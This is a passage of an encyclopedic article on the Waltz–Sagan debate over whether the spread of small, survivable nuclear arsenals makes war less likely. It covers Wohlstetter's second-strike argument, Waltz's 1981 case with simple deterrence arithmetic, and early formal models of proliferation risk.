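# The Waltz–Sagan debate: does the spread of small, survivable arsenals make war less likely?

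## What the debate is about, and what was believed before 1981

The Waltz–Sagan debate is a dispute in political science over whether the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries makes war more or less likely. Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013), an American theorist of international relations who taught at Berkeley, opened it in 1981 with a paper for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. He argued that a few weapons that can survive an attack are enough to make attacking their owner senseless, so the slow spread of such arsenals should make war less likely. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replied, from 1993 on, that large organizations run the weapons and make mistakes that Waltz did not account for. Those who side with Waltz are called proliferation optimists, and those who side with Sagan are called proliferation pessimists.

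The debate is about whether the world is safer when more states have small nuclear arsenals that can survive an attack. Even if a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attacker, the spread of nuclear weapons may not make the world safer, because real governments may never build arsenals that can survive, or may not keep them under control.

Waltz and Sagan set out their cases side by side in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995). The publisher summarized their positions as "more may be better" and "more will be worse". New editions followed in 2003 (*A Debate Renewed*) and 2012 (*An Enduring Debate*). Waltz's half stayed close to his 1981 paper. The National Interest's review of the second edition, *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, pointed out that Iraq had replaced Libya in a passage on how the bomb would make a troublesome state more careful. The book became a classroom staple.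 Arms Control Wonk's blog post *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) recommended it for teaching but called the contest unfair, since Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. That is a reasonable point about nuclear war, but it leaves out the wars that, on Waltz's account, fear of the bomb prevents.

### What a deterrent has to do

*The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz, 1981) distinguishes two ways of dissuading an attacker that are confused in everyday speech. Defence dissuades by making the attack fail. Waltz's example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its German border, which could not hurt Germany and were meant only to make invasion look hopeless. Deterrence dissuades by threatening punishment. A British missile submarine cannot stop a warhead from landing on London, but its crew can destroy the attacker's cities.

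A threat to retaliate works only if something is left to carry it out. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that did much of its work for the US Air Force, built his best-known essay, *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), on this point. He wrote that to deter an attack, a country needs "a capability to strike second". A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the opponent's weapons before anyone can use them, and a second-strike force can survive one and still hit back. A weapon that is good for a first strike may be useless for a second. Wohlstetter's example was a squadron of heavy bombers which, with its tankers and other equipment, cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years. If it was parked without protection, one Soviet missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy it. Even after allowing for missiles that fail or miss, he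 put the attacker's cost advantage at ten to one or better.

Strategists call a force survivable when some part of it is likely to outlast an attack because it is hidden, mobile or protected. Britain relies on hiding its missile submarines, and Kristensen and Korda (2026) report in *World nuclear forces*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that it keeps at least one on patrol at all times. That submarine could still retaliate if an enemy destroyed every base in Britain.

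Governments have two different reasons for attacking first, and much of the later argument depends on telling them apart. A preventive attack is made on a weaker rival before it grows stronger. Waltz took his example from the war plans of 1914, when Germany, caught between France and Russia, meant to beat France before Russia could mobilize. The example is slightly loose, since France was hardly weak. A clearer one is a nuclear state destroying a hostile state's small new nuclear force before it can grow. A pre-emptive attack is made by a government that believes, rightly or wrongly, that the other side is about to strike. The usual textbook case is 5 June 1967, when Israel, with Egyptian troops massed in Sinai, destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Historians still argue over whether Egypt was going to attack.

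### Why exposed weapons tempt both sides to shoot

Suppose that each of two enemies could wipe out the other's weapons with one surprise attack. Wohlstetter compared this to a gun duel in a Western. Striking first might let a country escape unharmed, and is also "the only way it can have a reasonable hope of emerging at all". War could start even if neither side wanted it, simply because each suspected that the other might attack.

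A little arithmetic makes the pressure visible. Say a government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival is about to attack. If it waits and the attack comes, it suffers damage *D*. If it strikes first, it suffers damage *S* from whatever weapons the rival has left. Counting nothing else, and treating peace as free, striking first looks better whenever

*p* × *D* > *S*, or in other words *p* > *S*/*D*.

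When the rival's weapons are in the open, *S* is small. If *D* is 100 and *S* is 5, a government gains by striking first once it thinks the chance of an attack is just over 5 per cent. If the rival hides its weapons and *S* rises to 90, the government would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that an attack was coming, and governments are almost never that sure.

The calculation also understates the danger because *p* isn't fixed. The rival is making the same calculation, and each side knows it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who became a leading nuclear strategist, worked on this problem at RAND. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he asked whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" as each side reacts to what the other fears, even when both are perfectly rational. Two years later, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he called for forces that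 need not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm. A commander whose weapons can survive an attack has time to find out whether the blips on the radar are missiles or meteors.

That temptation remains. Many modern missiles carry several warheads that can each hit a separate target, and Kristensen and Korda point out that one such missile can destroy the weapons in as many as ten silos. Leaders who fear losing their silos this way may feel pressure to launch early in a crisis. Russia and the United States have for decades given this as their reason for keeping missiles on high alert. About 2,100 to 2,200 warheads, nearly all of them Russian or American, are on high alert today. Both countries could also retaliate from submarines if they lost their silos, but a new nuclear state with one or two missile bases would have no such backup.

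### The belief that more nuclear states means more danger

Waltz wrote against two beliefs that most of his readers held. The first was that the world becomes more dangerous as more states get nuclear weapons. Any nuclear state might fire a weapon in anger or by accident, though nobody knows how likely that is, so the total risk should rise with the number of states. Many people also worried that, if stable and responsible governments are scarce, each new nuclear state is likely to be less stable than the last or to have a bitter enemy next door.

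President Kennedy gave the best-known expression of the fear that nuclear weapons would spread. On 21 March 1963, a reporter asked him whether there was still any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He then spoke of a president in the 1970s facing "15 or 20 or 25" of them. He also said that human history held more war than peace, and that no people likes to accept defeat.

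In early 2026, nine states had nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts their combined inventory at about 12,187 warheads. Russia and the United States own almost 86 per cent of these. The smaller arsenals matter most for Waltz's argument. Kristensen and Korda estimate that France has about 290 warheads, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60.

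In *Waltz Responds*, part of a later exchange with Sagan, Waltz compared Kennedy's figures with the actual number of nuclear states. It peaked at ten when the Soviet Union broke up and left weapons in several new states, fell to seven, and then rose to nine with Pakistan and North Korea. But Kennedy's forecast was conditional, "unless we are successful", and he was partly successful. A treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests followed within months, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounced the bomb, followed in 1968. Waltz also guessed too high. In 1981 he counted seven nuclear states after 35 years, or one every five years, and expected little change in that rate, which would have produced about sixteen by now.

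Waltz thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty had little to do with why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Most countries feel safe enough without them, he wrote, and a country that feels it cannot do without them is almost impossible to stop. Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, takes the opposite view. He told Brailovska (2026), in *The Limits of Nuclear Deterrence*, that having only nine nuclear states so long after the 1940s is "a testament to the success of the cooperative nonproliferation regime", meaning the treaty and the great powers that enforce it, sometimes selectively. The two accounts overlap, though, because Pauly also credits the American promise to use nuclear weapons to defend allies, and that promise is one reason countries such as South Korea have felt safe enough without their own.

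The disagreement matters because Waltz defended a slow spread and called the slowness fortunate. If treaties and pressure kept the spread slow, a government that took his advice and relaxed about proliferation might lose the condition he was counting on. The low number of nuclear states, whatever its cause, refutes only a forecast about how many there would be. It doesn't show whether a tenth nuclear state would make the world safer or more dangerous. That question has more practical importance now. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, warns that influential people, including some world leaders, are recommending nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack.

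### The belief that a reliable deterrent is hard to build

The second belief came largely from Wohlstetter, whose essay reached a wide public when *Foreign Affairs* printed it in January 1959. He was attacking the reassuring idea, current at the time, that two nuclear powers automatically deter each other. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that ten bombs deter only if they can reach their targets. He estimated that each bomber would have around a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a Soviet attack of that size, even if the ten were spread over ten sites in shelters that could withstand a blast anywhere outside the bomb crater.

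Surviving an attack was only one of six hurdles for a retaliatory force. The force had to be affordable and safe to run through years of peace. It then had to survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, and destroy its target despite shelters and evacuation. It had to clear every hurdle to succeed, so its overall chance was the product of its chances at each one. A bomber with an 80 per cent chance at each of the five wartime hurdles would succeed about one time in three.

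Weapons that met one requirement for retaliation tended to fall short on another. The Polaris submarines, then still in development, would be very hard to find, but orders might not reach them, and their small warheads would be less effective against a sheltered population. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in a city of 900,000 without shelters, but that good blast shelters would raise the number needed to about sixty.

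He was harshest about the Thor and Jupiter missiles that Washington was about to station in Europe. Their liquid oxygen could not stay in the tanks for long, so crews could not keep them ready to fire. They would also be so close to the Soviet Union that it could drop 50 to 100 times as much explosive power on them as on bases in America. Such missiles could take part in a first strike but probably not in a second, and he thought they would tend to provoke a war. He concluded from this that owning the bomb would not enable small countries to deter a Soviet attack, because they have less money and usually worse geography. He also warned that dispersing weapons, moving them about and keeping them on alert protects them from a planned attack but makes an unplanned war somewhat more likely, a trade-off Sagan would later emphasize.

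Wohlstetter's figures assume bombers on open airfields and a large Soviet missile force that he expected but had not yet seen. They also concern the hardest case, a small country facing a superpower, and apply much less to two modest arsenals facing each other. Others read the essay as a call for a very large force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* concluded from it that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal". Waltz (1990), in *Nuclear myths and political realities*, counted the idea that deterrence is highly problematic among the misguided beliefs that had given nuclear weapons a bad name. Yet he, like Wohlstetter, judged a deterrent by what would survive an attack, though he thought far less had to survive.

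### Optimists before Waltz

A French general had said so already. Pierre Gallois argued in the late 1950s that a small number of bombs, and of aircraft or missiles to carry them, could protect a threatened country from nuclear attack, and that alliances no longer could, since no ally would commit suicide for another. He imagined a defender with some 400 underground launch sites and worked out that an attacker would need between 5,000 and 25,000 missiles to destroy them. Wohlstetter answered in a footnote that the sum depended on the accuracy and power of the attacking missiles and the strength of the shelters, which Gallois had not specified. (Four hundred buried launchers is also a generous notion of a small force.)

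Woods (2002), in *Reflections on nuclear optimism*, traces the idea from Gallois through the 1970s. In that decade, R. Robert Sandoval compared a country that defended its borders with nuclear weapons to a porcupine walking through the forest, no threat to its neighbours and too prickly to swallow. John Weltman made a scholarly case for the idea in *World Politics* in 1980. Waltz had published a version of his argument in a US government volume in 1979.

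Gallois was optimistic, but he doubted that every government would learn caution from the bomb, and according to Woods he wanted a "double-check" system that would let the United States block the use of the weapons it helped to spread. Waltz dropped both reservations. In his version, any state that wants to survive will learn caution from nuclear weapons, and no outside power needs a veto over their use.

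## 1981: Waltz's argument that a few surviving weapons are enough

Waltz's 1981 paper was number 171 of the Adelphi Papers, the London institute's series of short studies on strategy. Waltz began by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. A government that goes to war with conventional weapons doesn't know whether it will win, but it usually expects to survive a defeat. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in 1853 and 1854 because they expected an easy victory. Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 because they were counting on a series of events that was possible but not very likely: Germany would beat the Soviet Union, Japan would dig in behind a defensive perimeter, and after a year or two the Americans would tire and settle. Leaders can talk themselves into wars like these because any defeat would be far off and the damage limited.

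Waltz thought most wars came from miscalculation, and that nuclear weapons made miscalculation less likely. A conventional attacker has to compare armies, allies, generals and national morale, and often gets the comparison wrong. When both sides have nuclear weapons, the attacker is unsure whether it will survive, and it needs only a rough estimate of how many warheads might come back, since each one can wreck a city. Even an estimate that is off by a factor of five hardly matters, because a government that expects to lose somewhere between two cities and ten no longer wants the war.

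Waltz concluded that a country in a conventional world can sensibly attack if it thinks success is probable, but in a nuclear world only if it thinks success is assured. The defender can therefore deter an attack without making retaliation certain, as long as the attacker isn't sure of success.

### How small a chance of retaliation will do

Waltz wrote no equations, but a short one captures the rule. Suppose an attack brings a gain *G* if no retaliation follows, and a net loss *L* if retaliation lands, which happens with probability *q*. On average the attacker can expect (1 − *q*) × *G* − *q* × *L*. That is negative, and the threat deters, whenever

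*q* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If losing a few cities is a thousand times as bad as winning the disputed province is good, so that *L* = 1,000*G*, a 0.1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. If the loss is only five times the gain, the chance must be about 17 per cent. Wohlstetter had multiplied the chances of clearing each hurdle to show how unlikely a small force could be to retaliate successfully. Waltz answered, in these terms, that a poor chance of retaliation can still be far higher than the chance needed to deter.

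The inequality assumes that a government loses nothing by keeping the peace. A government that expects to suffer badly if it does nothing will accept more risk. If it expects to lose *C* by not attacking, the chance of retaliation needed to deter it rises to (*G* + *C*)/(*G* + *L*). With *L* at 1,000*G* and *C* at 100*G*, that is 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Wohlstetter had imagined Soviet leaders in this position after a disastrous defeat in a peripheral war, with revolt spreading towards Russia. Waltz found this silly. He wrote that defeat in a peripheral war may be embarrassing but is hardly a disaster, and that nobody had explained how a nuclear strike on an enemy able to strike back would rescue a collapsing regime. He also expected other governments to take great care not to drive a nuclear state to desperation. That is a sensible hope, but it makes peace depend on the stronger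 side's prudence as well as the weaker side's bombs.

### Ten real weapons and ten dummies

A deterrent force, Waltz wrote, must meet three requirements:

1. Some part of it must appear able to survive an attack and launch one of its own.
2. Its survival must not depend on firing early, in response to what may be a false alarm.
3. Nobody must be able to set the weapons off by accident or without authority.

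Waltz thought new nuclear states could meet all three requirements. Nuclear weapons are fairly small and light, so they are easy to hide and move. He remarked that everyone seemed to believe terrorists could hide a bomb, and asked why a government could not. Delivery would not need advanced missiles either, since a truck could carry a bomb over a border and a small boat could attack a port. A lesser nuclear state might deploy "ten real weapons and ten dummies" and let its neighbours think it had more.

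If an attacker targets ten warheads and has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.9^10, or 35 per cent. That leaves a 65 per cent chance that at least one survives. The last column below shows how large the loss from retaliation must be, relative to the gain from attacking, for that chance to deter the attacker.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Chance that at least one of ten survives | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
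|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 9.6% | 9.5 |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 99 |

An attacker who misses only one warhead in a thousand still has reason to hold back if the harm from losing a city would be a hundred times the benefit of winning. The dummies further improve the defender's odds if the attacker can't tell them from real warheads. If the attacker hits eighteen of the twenty real and dummy warheads at random, at least one real warhead survives about three times in four.

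These figures cover only survival, and a surviving warhead may still fail to reach its target. If each survivor had an even chance of getting there, the 65 per cent would fall to 40 and the 9.6 per cent to about 5. A bigger weakness is the assumption that the weapons survive or fail independently. A spy with a list of the hiding places, or a strike that cuts off the only people able to give the order, could disable all ten together. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables many supposedly independent parts. If there is an even chance that the attacker has the list, the chance of retaliation can't exceed 50 per cent however many warheads the defender builds. That is still ample to deter an attack when the loss is a thousand times the gain, but the calculation is very different from the one in the table if the attacker is almost sure of having the list.

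Waltz argued that an attacker can hardly ever be sure of destroying every warhead. It would have to know how many there were, where they were, and that none would move or be fired before it struck, and it would have to be certain that this information was right. He accepted that a country still working towards its first bomb was easier to attack, as Israel had just shown by bombing Iraq's reactor in June 1981.

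He offered less support for the second and third requirements. He argued that new nuclear states would have every incentive to look after their weapons, since nobody wants to suffer retaliation for an accident. A country able to build a bomb would have trained scientists and engineers, and one that bought its bombs would have to hire technicians. The older nuclear powers had also kept control of crude early forces when they were most hostile to one another. This shows that governments want control and that several have kept it, but not that the next one will.

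### What the generals could promise Kennedy

Waltz's best-known example comes from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and considered bombing them. He wrote that the Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 per cent of the missiles but would not guarantee destroying all of them.

The real offer was worse than that. According to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Kennedy on 21 October that the best the military could offer was to destroy 90 per cent of the *known* missiles. Officials assumed that about 48 were on the island and had located about 30. Such a strike would therefore destroy about 27 missiles and leave about 21, although the CIA thought that only 8 to 12 of all those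 in Cuba were ready to fire. The plan called for about 250 sorties against the launchers alone, with six aircraft attacking each launcher. One participant later recalled in Time that General Walter Sweeney, head of the Tactical Air Command, had warned that "one or two or five" might be left. The participant said he knew at that moment that Kennedy would choose a naval quarantine instead.

The Cuban case supports Waltz's point that it is hard to promise to destroy every missile, but it is weaker support for his claim that a few surviving weapons are enough to deter. The missiles belonged to the Soviet Union, which had other nuclear weapons at home, so Kennedy wasn't facing a small isolated arsenal. His brother Robert, the attorney general, opposed the air strike partly because it would be "a Pearl Harbor type of attack" and partly because the Soviet response might lead to general nuclear war.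 President Kennedy still ordered the military to be ready to strike from the Monday morning. The National Interest's reviewer added that the Americans entered the confrontation knowing it could end in general war, and would probably have invaded Cuba at the end of the month without a settlement, even though they believed some of the missiles would be working by then. This suggests that American leaders did not treat a 0.1 per cent risk as prohibitive.

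### Could China deter the Soviet Union?

China in the 1970s was a harder test of Waltz's argument than two weak states deterring each other, because its enemy was a superpower. Waltz took his figures from a 1979 study by the pseudonymous "Justin Galen", who credited China with 60 to 80 medium-range missiles, as many intermediate-range ones and 80 obsolete bombers. Galen doubted that this was enough to deter the Soviet Union, because the missiles were inaccurate, the bombers might not get through, and the Russians had almost certainly located virtually all of them.

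Waltz focused on the word "virtually". With 200 missiles and bombers, the low end of Galen's count, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one would still leave at least one intact 87 per cent of the time. Waltz asked what political aim would be worth risking Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk, with no way of being sure that Moscow would not be destroyed too. Geoffrey Kemp had earlier estimated that China could probably hit the ten largest Soviet cities, which held a quarter of the country's industrial capacity and a quarter of its urban population. Waltz added that China need only appear able to do it. But the Chinese example involves 200 delivery systems, so it doesn't establish that ten would have been enough.

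Waltz's argument depends on how much damage a government will risk. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, had thought that deterring Moscow required the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half to two-thirds of its industry. Waltz called such estimates absurdly high. He asked whether Libya would try to destroy Israel's weapons if two surviving bombs might fall on Tripoli and Benghazi.

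Many others have shared Waltz's view. Boyd (2016), in *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*, collected some of their statements. Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, wrote in 1959 that a small country certain of delivering a single thermonuclear bomb on Moscow would give the Soviet government "much pause". McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, thought that leaders would see any decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities as a catastrophic blunder. Boyd's own evidence comes from American efforts against nuclear terrorism. The United States has put some 1,400 radiation detectors in its ports and pays to secure nuclear material abroad, all to prevent a single explosion. He infers that American leaders would not risk one bomb on one of their cities in a war of choice.

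The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press disagree. Boyd reports their view that both world wars began with gambles bigger than the prospect of losing a city. In 2006 they also calculated that an American first strike would have a better than 95 per cent chance of destroying all twenty of the long-range missiles that China then kept in silos. A chance of retaliation below 5 per cent deters only if the loss is at least nineteen times the gain. Boyd answers that an attacker would also have to worry about shorter-range weapons, warheads in storage and a bomb smuggled in by boat months later. He is more convincing about what might survive, but his evidence about what leaders will risk is weaker than it looks. Buying a port detector is a very small sacrifice for a government compared with backing down over something it cares about, so the purchase doesn't reveal much about what the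 same government would do in a crisis.

If a few weapons are enough to deter an attack, a state doesn't need to match an enemy's thousands. Waltz therefore expected new nuclear states to stop at a modest number, as Britain, France and China had. He thought some would also save money, because a country such as Pakistan could build a few bombs instead of entering a ruinous conventional arms race with India.

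### Would a weak state carry out its threat?

A surviving warhead deters only if the attacker thinks that someone might use it. An old objection is that a country that has suffered a nuclear attack has little reason to retaliate, because its threat to retaliate has already failed to prevent one. Destroying the enemy's cities won't restore its own, and may lead the enemy to destroy those that are left. A ruthless attacker might expect the victim to see this and hold back.

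Waltz thought strategists should focus on the attacker's decision rather than the victim's. The victim may well hesitate to retaliate, but the attacker has to risk its cities by assuming it will. In the inequality, *q* is the chance that a weapon survives and reaches its target, multiplied by the chance that somebody gives the order to use it. If the first is 65 per cent and the second is 50 per cent, *q* is still about 33 per cent.

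He also argued that small states find it easier than great powers to make such threats believable. During the Cold War, the United States had to persuade Moscow that it would risk the destruction of New York to defend Hamburg. A smaller nuclear state promises to protect only itself. It could also lose so much so quickly in a conventional war that its enemies would readily believe it might use the bomb as a last resort, even if it suffered a nuclear attack in return.

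South Africa's leaders were less confident. In the 1970s and 1980s they secretly built six bombs, in case Soviet- and Cuban-backed forces in Angola threatened the country. Boyd describes a plan to send gradually stronger signals, ending with an open threat to use the weapons on the battlefield. Some of those involved doubted that the threat would be credible, and they never agreed on what to do if it failed. Strategists call the underlying problem escalation dominance. A much stronger attacker can strike only military targets and keep the threat to destroy cities in reserve, so the victim always has something left to lose. But deterrence depends on what the other side believes, and because no invasion came, Moscow's view of the six bombs was never tested.

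Waltz thought small arsenals would protect their owners but would not be useful for extortion, because a nuclear threat is hard to believe unless the state making it has already put a great deal into the fight. He allowed that nuclear threats may have worked twice. Truman may have used one in 1946 to get Soviet troops out of Azerbaijan in northern Iran, and Eisenhower may have used one in 1953 to hasten the end of the Korean War. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and by 1953 it had fought for years in Korea, so a threat to go further was plausible. A new nuclear state would seldom have either advantage. Waltz imagined an Arab state threatening to destroy Tel Aviv unless Israel left the West Bank, and concluded that nobody would believe the threat, since carrying it out would endanger the state that made it.

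### Leaders who count costs

Many of Waltz's readers worried mainly about whether some rulers would weigh the consequences of war rationally. In reply, Waltz used the two rulers whom Westerners then most often called irrational. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped goading Britain as soon as it seemed that British troops might come. When Libya and Egypt exchanged air raids in July 1977, Muammar Gaddafi kept the fighting limited and accepted mediation by other Arab leaders. Waltz argued that such men need not reason intricately so long as they are "sensitive to costs", a phrase he took from the Israeli scholar Shai Feldman. In his view, they want a country left to rule, and a few weapons could destroy much of it. More than a quarter of Egypt's people lived in four cities, and more than a quarter of Syria's in three.

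Michael Krepon, in his Arms Control Wonk post, accused Waltz of assuming "ever-present rationality". That isn't quite fair, since Waltz said that nuclear peace depends on an aversion to catastrophic risks, which is a lower standard. Still, every ruler of every nuclear state has to meet it. Also, the fact that two dictators without nuclear weapons backed away from stronger opponents is weak evidence of how a dictator with them would behave.

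Hitler is the obvious hard case for Waltz's argument. Waltz thought that Hitler calculated realistically from 1936 to 1939, and that the prospect of sudden mass death in Germany would have stopped him. By 1945, Hitler might have fired every weapon he had. Waltz replied that a beaten ruler loses his authority (Hitler apparently ordered gas warfare that year and nobody obeyed) and that no enemy would press a nuclear state to unconditional surrender in the first place.

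### What Waltz did not claim

Waltz wanted nuclear weapons to spread gradually, which he thought better than either a rapid spread or none, because governments need time to learn what the weapons are good for and how they limit what a state can safely do. He rejected handing out bombs, though the slogan "more may be better" makes the paper sound like a call for it. He thought Washington should sometimes press a country to stop and sometimes quietly let it go ahead.

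Waltz was also writing about a world with two superpowers. With only two, each knows who its main enemy is and can measure that enemy's strength without guessing which allies will join a war. He treated this as a cause of the long peace separate from nuclear weapons, and did so again in 1988 in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, which put the chance of major war among nuclear states at close to zero. The Soviet Union collapsed three years later. In 2010, in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he maintained his claim about the weapons and pointed out that peace among the major powers had outlasted the Cold War. But if having two superpowers helped keep the peace before 1991, those decades can't all count as evidence that nuclear weapons prevent war.

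Waltz thought that nuclear weapons protect only their owner's territory and, if its commitment is plain enough, other interests that everyone can see are vital to it. They don't protect land whose ownership is in dispute. Israel, he wrote, would still have to be ready to fight conventionally for the West Bank and Gaza, because no one would believe it would risk national suicide to hold them. Great powers could also go on fighting where little was at stake, as the United States did in Vietnam.

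If deterrence failed, Waltz expected a few carefully aimed warheads to sober everyone up and end the fighting quickly. In his 1990 restatement, he rejected the belief that a breakdown of deterrence would mean Armageddon. The National Interest's reviewer objected that Waltz offered no evidence for this, and cited Eisenhower's private view that the United States, once in a nuclear war, would have to keep firing until it had destroyed its opponent. Waltz's expectation also fits awkwardly with his own theory, in which fear of unlimited loss keeps the threshold so low. An attacker who shared his confidence that a nuclear war would stop after a few warheads would assign a smaller value to *L* and be harder to deter. Waltz would reply that no attacker can know in advance where the war will stop.

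### If each side deters the other, who gives way?

The same reviewer's deeper complaint was that Waltz wrote as though every war has an attacker, whom the bomb deters, and a defender, whom it protects. Many wars don't begin like that. In 1939 neither Hitler nor Britain was trying to start a war with the other, and each hoped the other would back down over Poland. If both had owned nuclear weapons, it isn't clear which would have given way.

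Before nuclear weapons, the weaker side tended to yield. If a small arsenal is as good as a large one, military strength no longer settles disputes. They become what Schelling called contests in risk-taking, which the side more willing to risk war wins. Governments would then have reason to build a reputation for toughness, and even for recklessness. A government that believed Waltz might conclude that it could safely make threats because its opponent was bound to back down. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, said in 1961 that one of the quickest ways to get a nuclear war was for both sides to be persuaded that neither would fight.

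Waltz answered this in the 1981 paper with the "balance of resolve", a term he took from the political scientist Glenn Snyder. When both sides can retaliate, the one with more at stake will run the greater risk, and a country usually cares more about keeping its own territory than a rival does about taking it. In terms of the inequality, a side with a stake *V* in a dispute should accept a risk of nuclear war up to *V*/(*V* + *L*). Suppose each side's loss from nuclear war, *L*, is 1,000. If the challenger's stake is 1 and the defender's is 10, the challenger should drop out once the risk passes 0.1 per cent, while the defender can hold on until it nears 1 per cent. If both sides know this, the challenger never starts the confrontation.

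Cold War Europe fits Waltz's argument fairly well. The Soviet Union cared more about Eastern Europe, so when Hungary rebelled in 1956 Washington assured Moscow that it would not interfere. The United States cared more about Western Europe, and there was not even a skirmish along the long border between the two halves of the continent. The reviewer attributed the calm instead to clear American nuclear superiority, which gave Moscow reason to yield until about 1963, and to a political understanding over Europe that the two sides had reached by the time that superiority was lost. He also pointed out that Soviet policy hardened after the first Soviet bomb in 1949, when Waltz's theory implies it should have become more cautious.

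Waltz's answer fails when both sides put their stake at 10. The inequality then sets the same limit for both, so neither can tell who should stop first, and each has a reason to exaggerate how much it cares. Waltz expected nuclear states to grope their way to an agreement about whose interests were vital, because the alternative was so dangerous. They often will, but only by going through the contest that worried the reviewer.

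A passage in the later book illustrates the difficulty. Waltz wrote that if Washington had thought in 1990 that Iraq had a few bombs, it would have had to handle the invasion of Kuwait differently, perhaps with only an embargo. Kuwait did not belong to Iraq, so the balance-of-resolve argument implies that Iraqi bombs would have done little to protect the conquest. Waltz evidently thought they would have protected it, because once Iraqi troops were in Kuwait, the Americans would have had to shoot first.

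## 1981–1985: how risk changes as the number of armed states grows

Waltz expected the world to have "ten or twelve or eighteen" nuclear states someday. But his deterrence argument concerns one attacker deciding whether to attack one defender. It doesn't show how dangerous a world with eighteen arsenals would be overall, since each new arsenal may prevent some wars but also adds a chance of accident. In the early 1980s a few political scientists and economists tried to calculate that overall danger with mathematical models. Woods calls their work the fourth wave of nuclear optimism, following Gallois, the writers of the 1970s and Waltz.

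### Danger that rises before it falls

In *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982) assumed that a conflict between a nuclear state and a non-nuclear one may turn nuclear, but that a conflict between two nuclear states probably won't, because each fears retaliation. They then built an expected-utility model, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability, to work out when a government would start a conflict if both sides, one side or neither had the bomb. They concluded that as more states acquire nuclear weapons, the chance of a two-sided conflict turning nuclear first rises and then falls, reaching zero when every state has them.

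A simple count, much cruder than their model, shows why the curve has this shape. If *n* out of *N* countries have the bomb, then in *n* × (*N* − *n*) pairs only one country has it. On their assumptions, all the danger comes from those pairs. Among five countries, there are four such pairs when one country has the bomb, six when two or three do, four when four do, and none when all five do.

The case for selective spread is that if only one of two bitter rivals has the bomb, giving it to the other removes the imbalance between them. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker thought such imbalances might be more dangerous than proliferation, and Woods quotes their view that "proliferation is conducive to world peace".

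The same count is much less encouraging for the whole world. Nine of the United Nations' 193 members have nuclear weapons, so there are 1,656 one-sided pairs. A tenth nuclear state would remove nine of these and create 183 new ones. With eighteen nuclear states there would be 3,150, and the number would keep rising until about 96 countries had nuclear weapons. By this count, danger is still increasing at every number of nuclear states Waltz mentioned. Most of these pairs will never fight, so the count is more useful for a region of hostile neighbours than for the whole world.

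The zero at the end of the curve depends on the assumption that two nuclear states never fight a nuclear war. If the risk for such a pair were only a tenth of the risk for a one-sided pair, a fully armed world, with 18,528 pairs of nuclear states, would have a higher total risk than today's world. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker reported that the evidence supported their assumption, but in 1982 there was little evidence. Seven nuclear states made only 21 pairs, few of them hostile. The most serious fighting within any pair, between Soviet and Chinese troops on their border in 1969, had stopped well short of nuclear use.

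Later modellers have relaxed the assumption. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* (2025) models two states in a dispute over which neither would deliberately start a nuclear war. Their conventional forces still affect the risk of nuclear war, because a conventional fight can escalate out of control. If so, the risk for two nuclear states depends on how they confront each other and need not be close to zero.

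### More states that could start a war, each less willing

The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito came to the subject from the study of arms races. They had modelled a missile war with equations for how fast each side fires and how quickly it loses missiles and cities. According to O'Neill's *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (1990), they and others used this approach to find the smallest arsenal that guarantees deterrence. If both sides disarm below that level, an attacker may be able to survive the retaliation, so some disarmament can lead to war and some arms races can lead to peace. *Arms Races and War Initiation* (1986) objected that these results depend on questionable assumptions about when a government would attack and what a nuclear war would be like.

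In *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war*, Intriligator and Brito (1981) argued that the probability of nuclear war may rise and then fall as the number of nuclear states grows. Each new nuclear state could start a nuclear war, but it could also retaliate, which should make the others more careful. In 1983 they and Adele Wick edited *Strategies for Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, which covered both sides of the argument, with a chapter by Waltz and a critical one by Bruce Russett.

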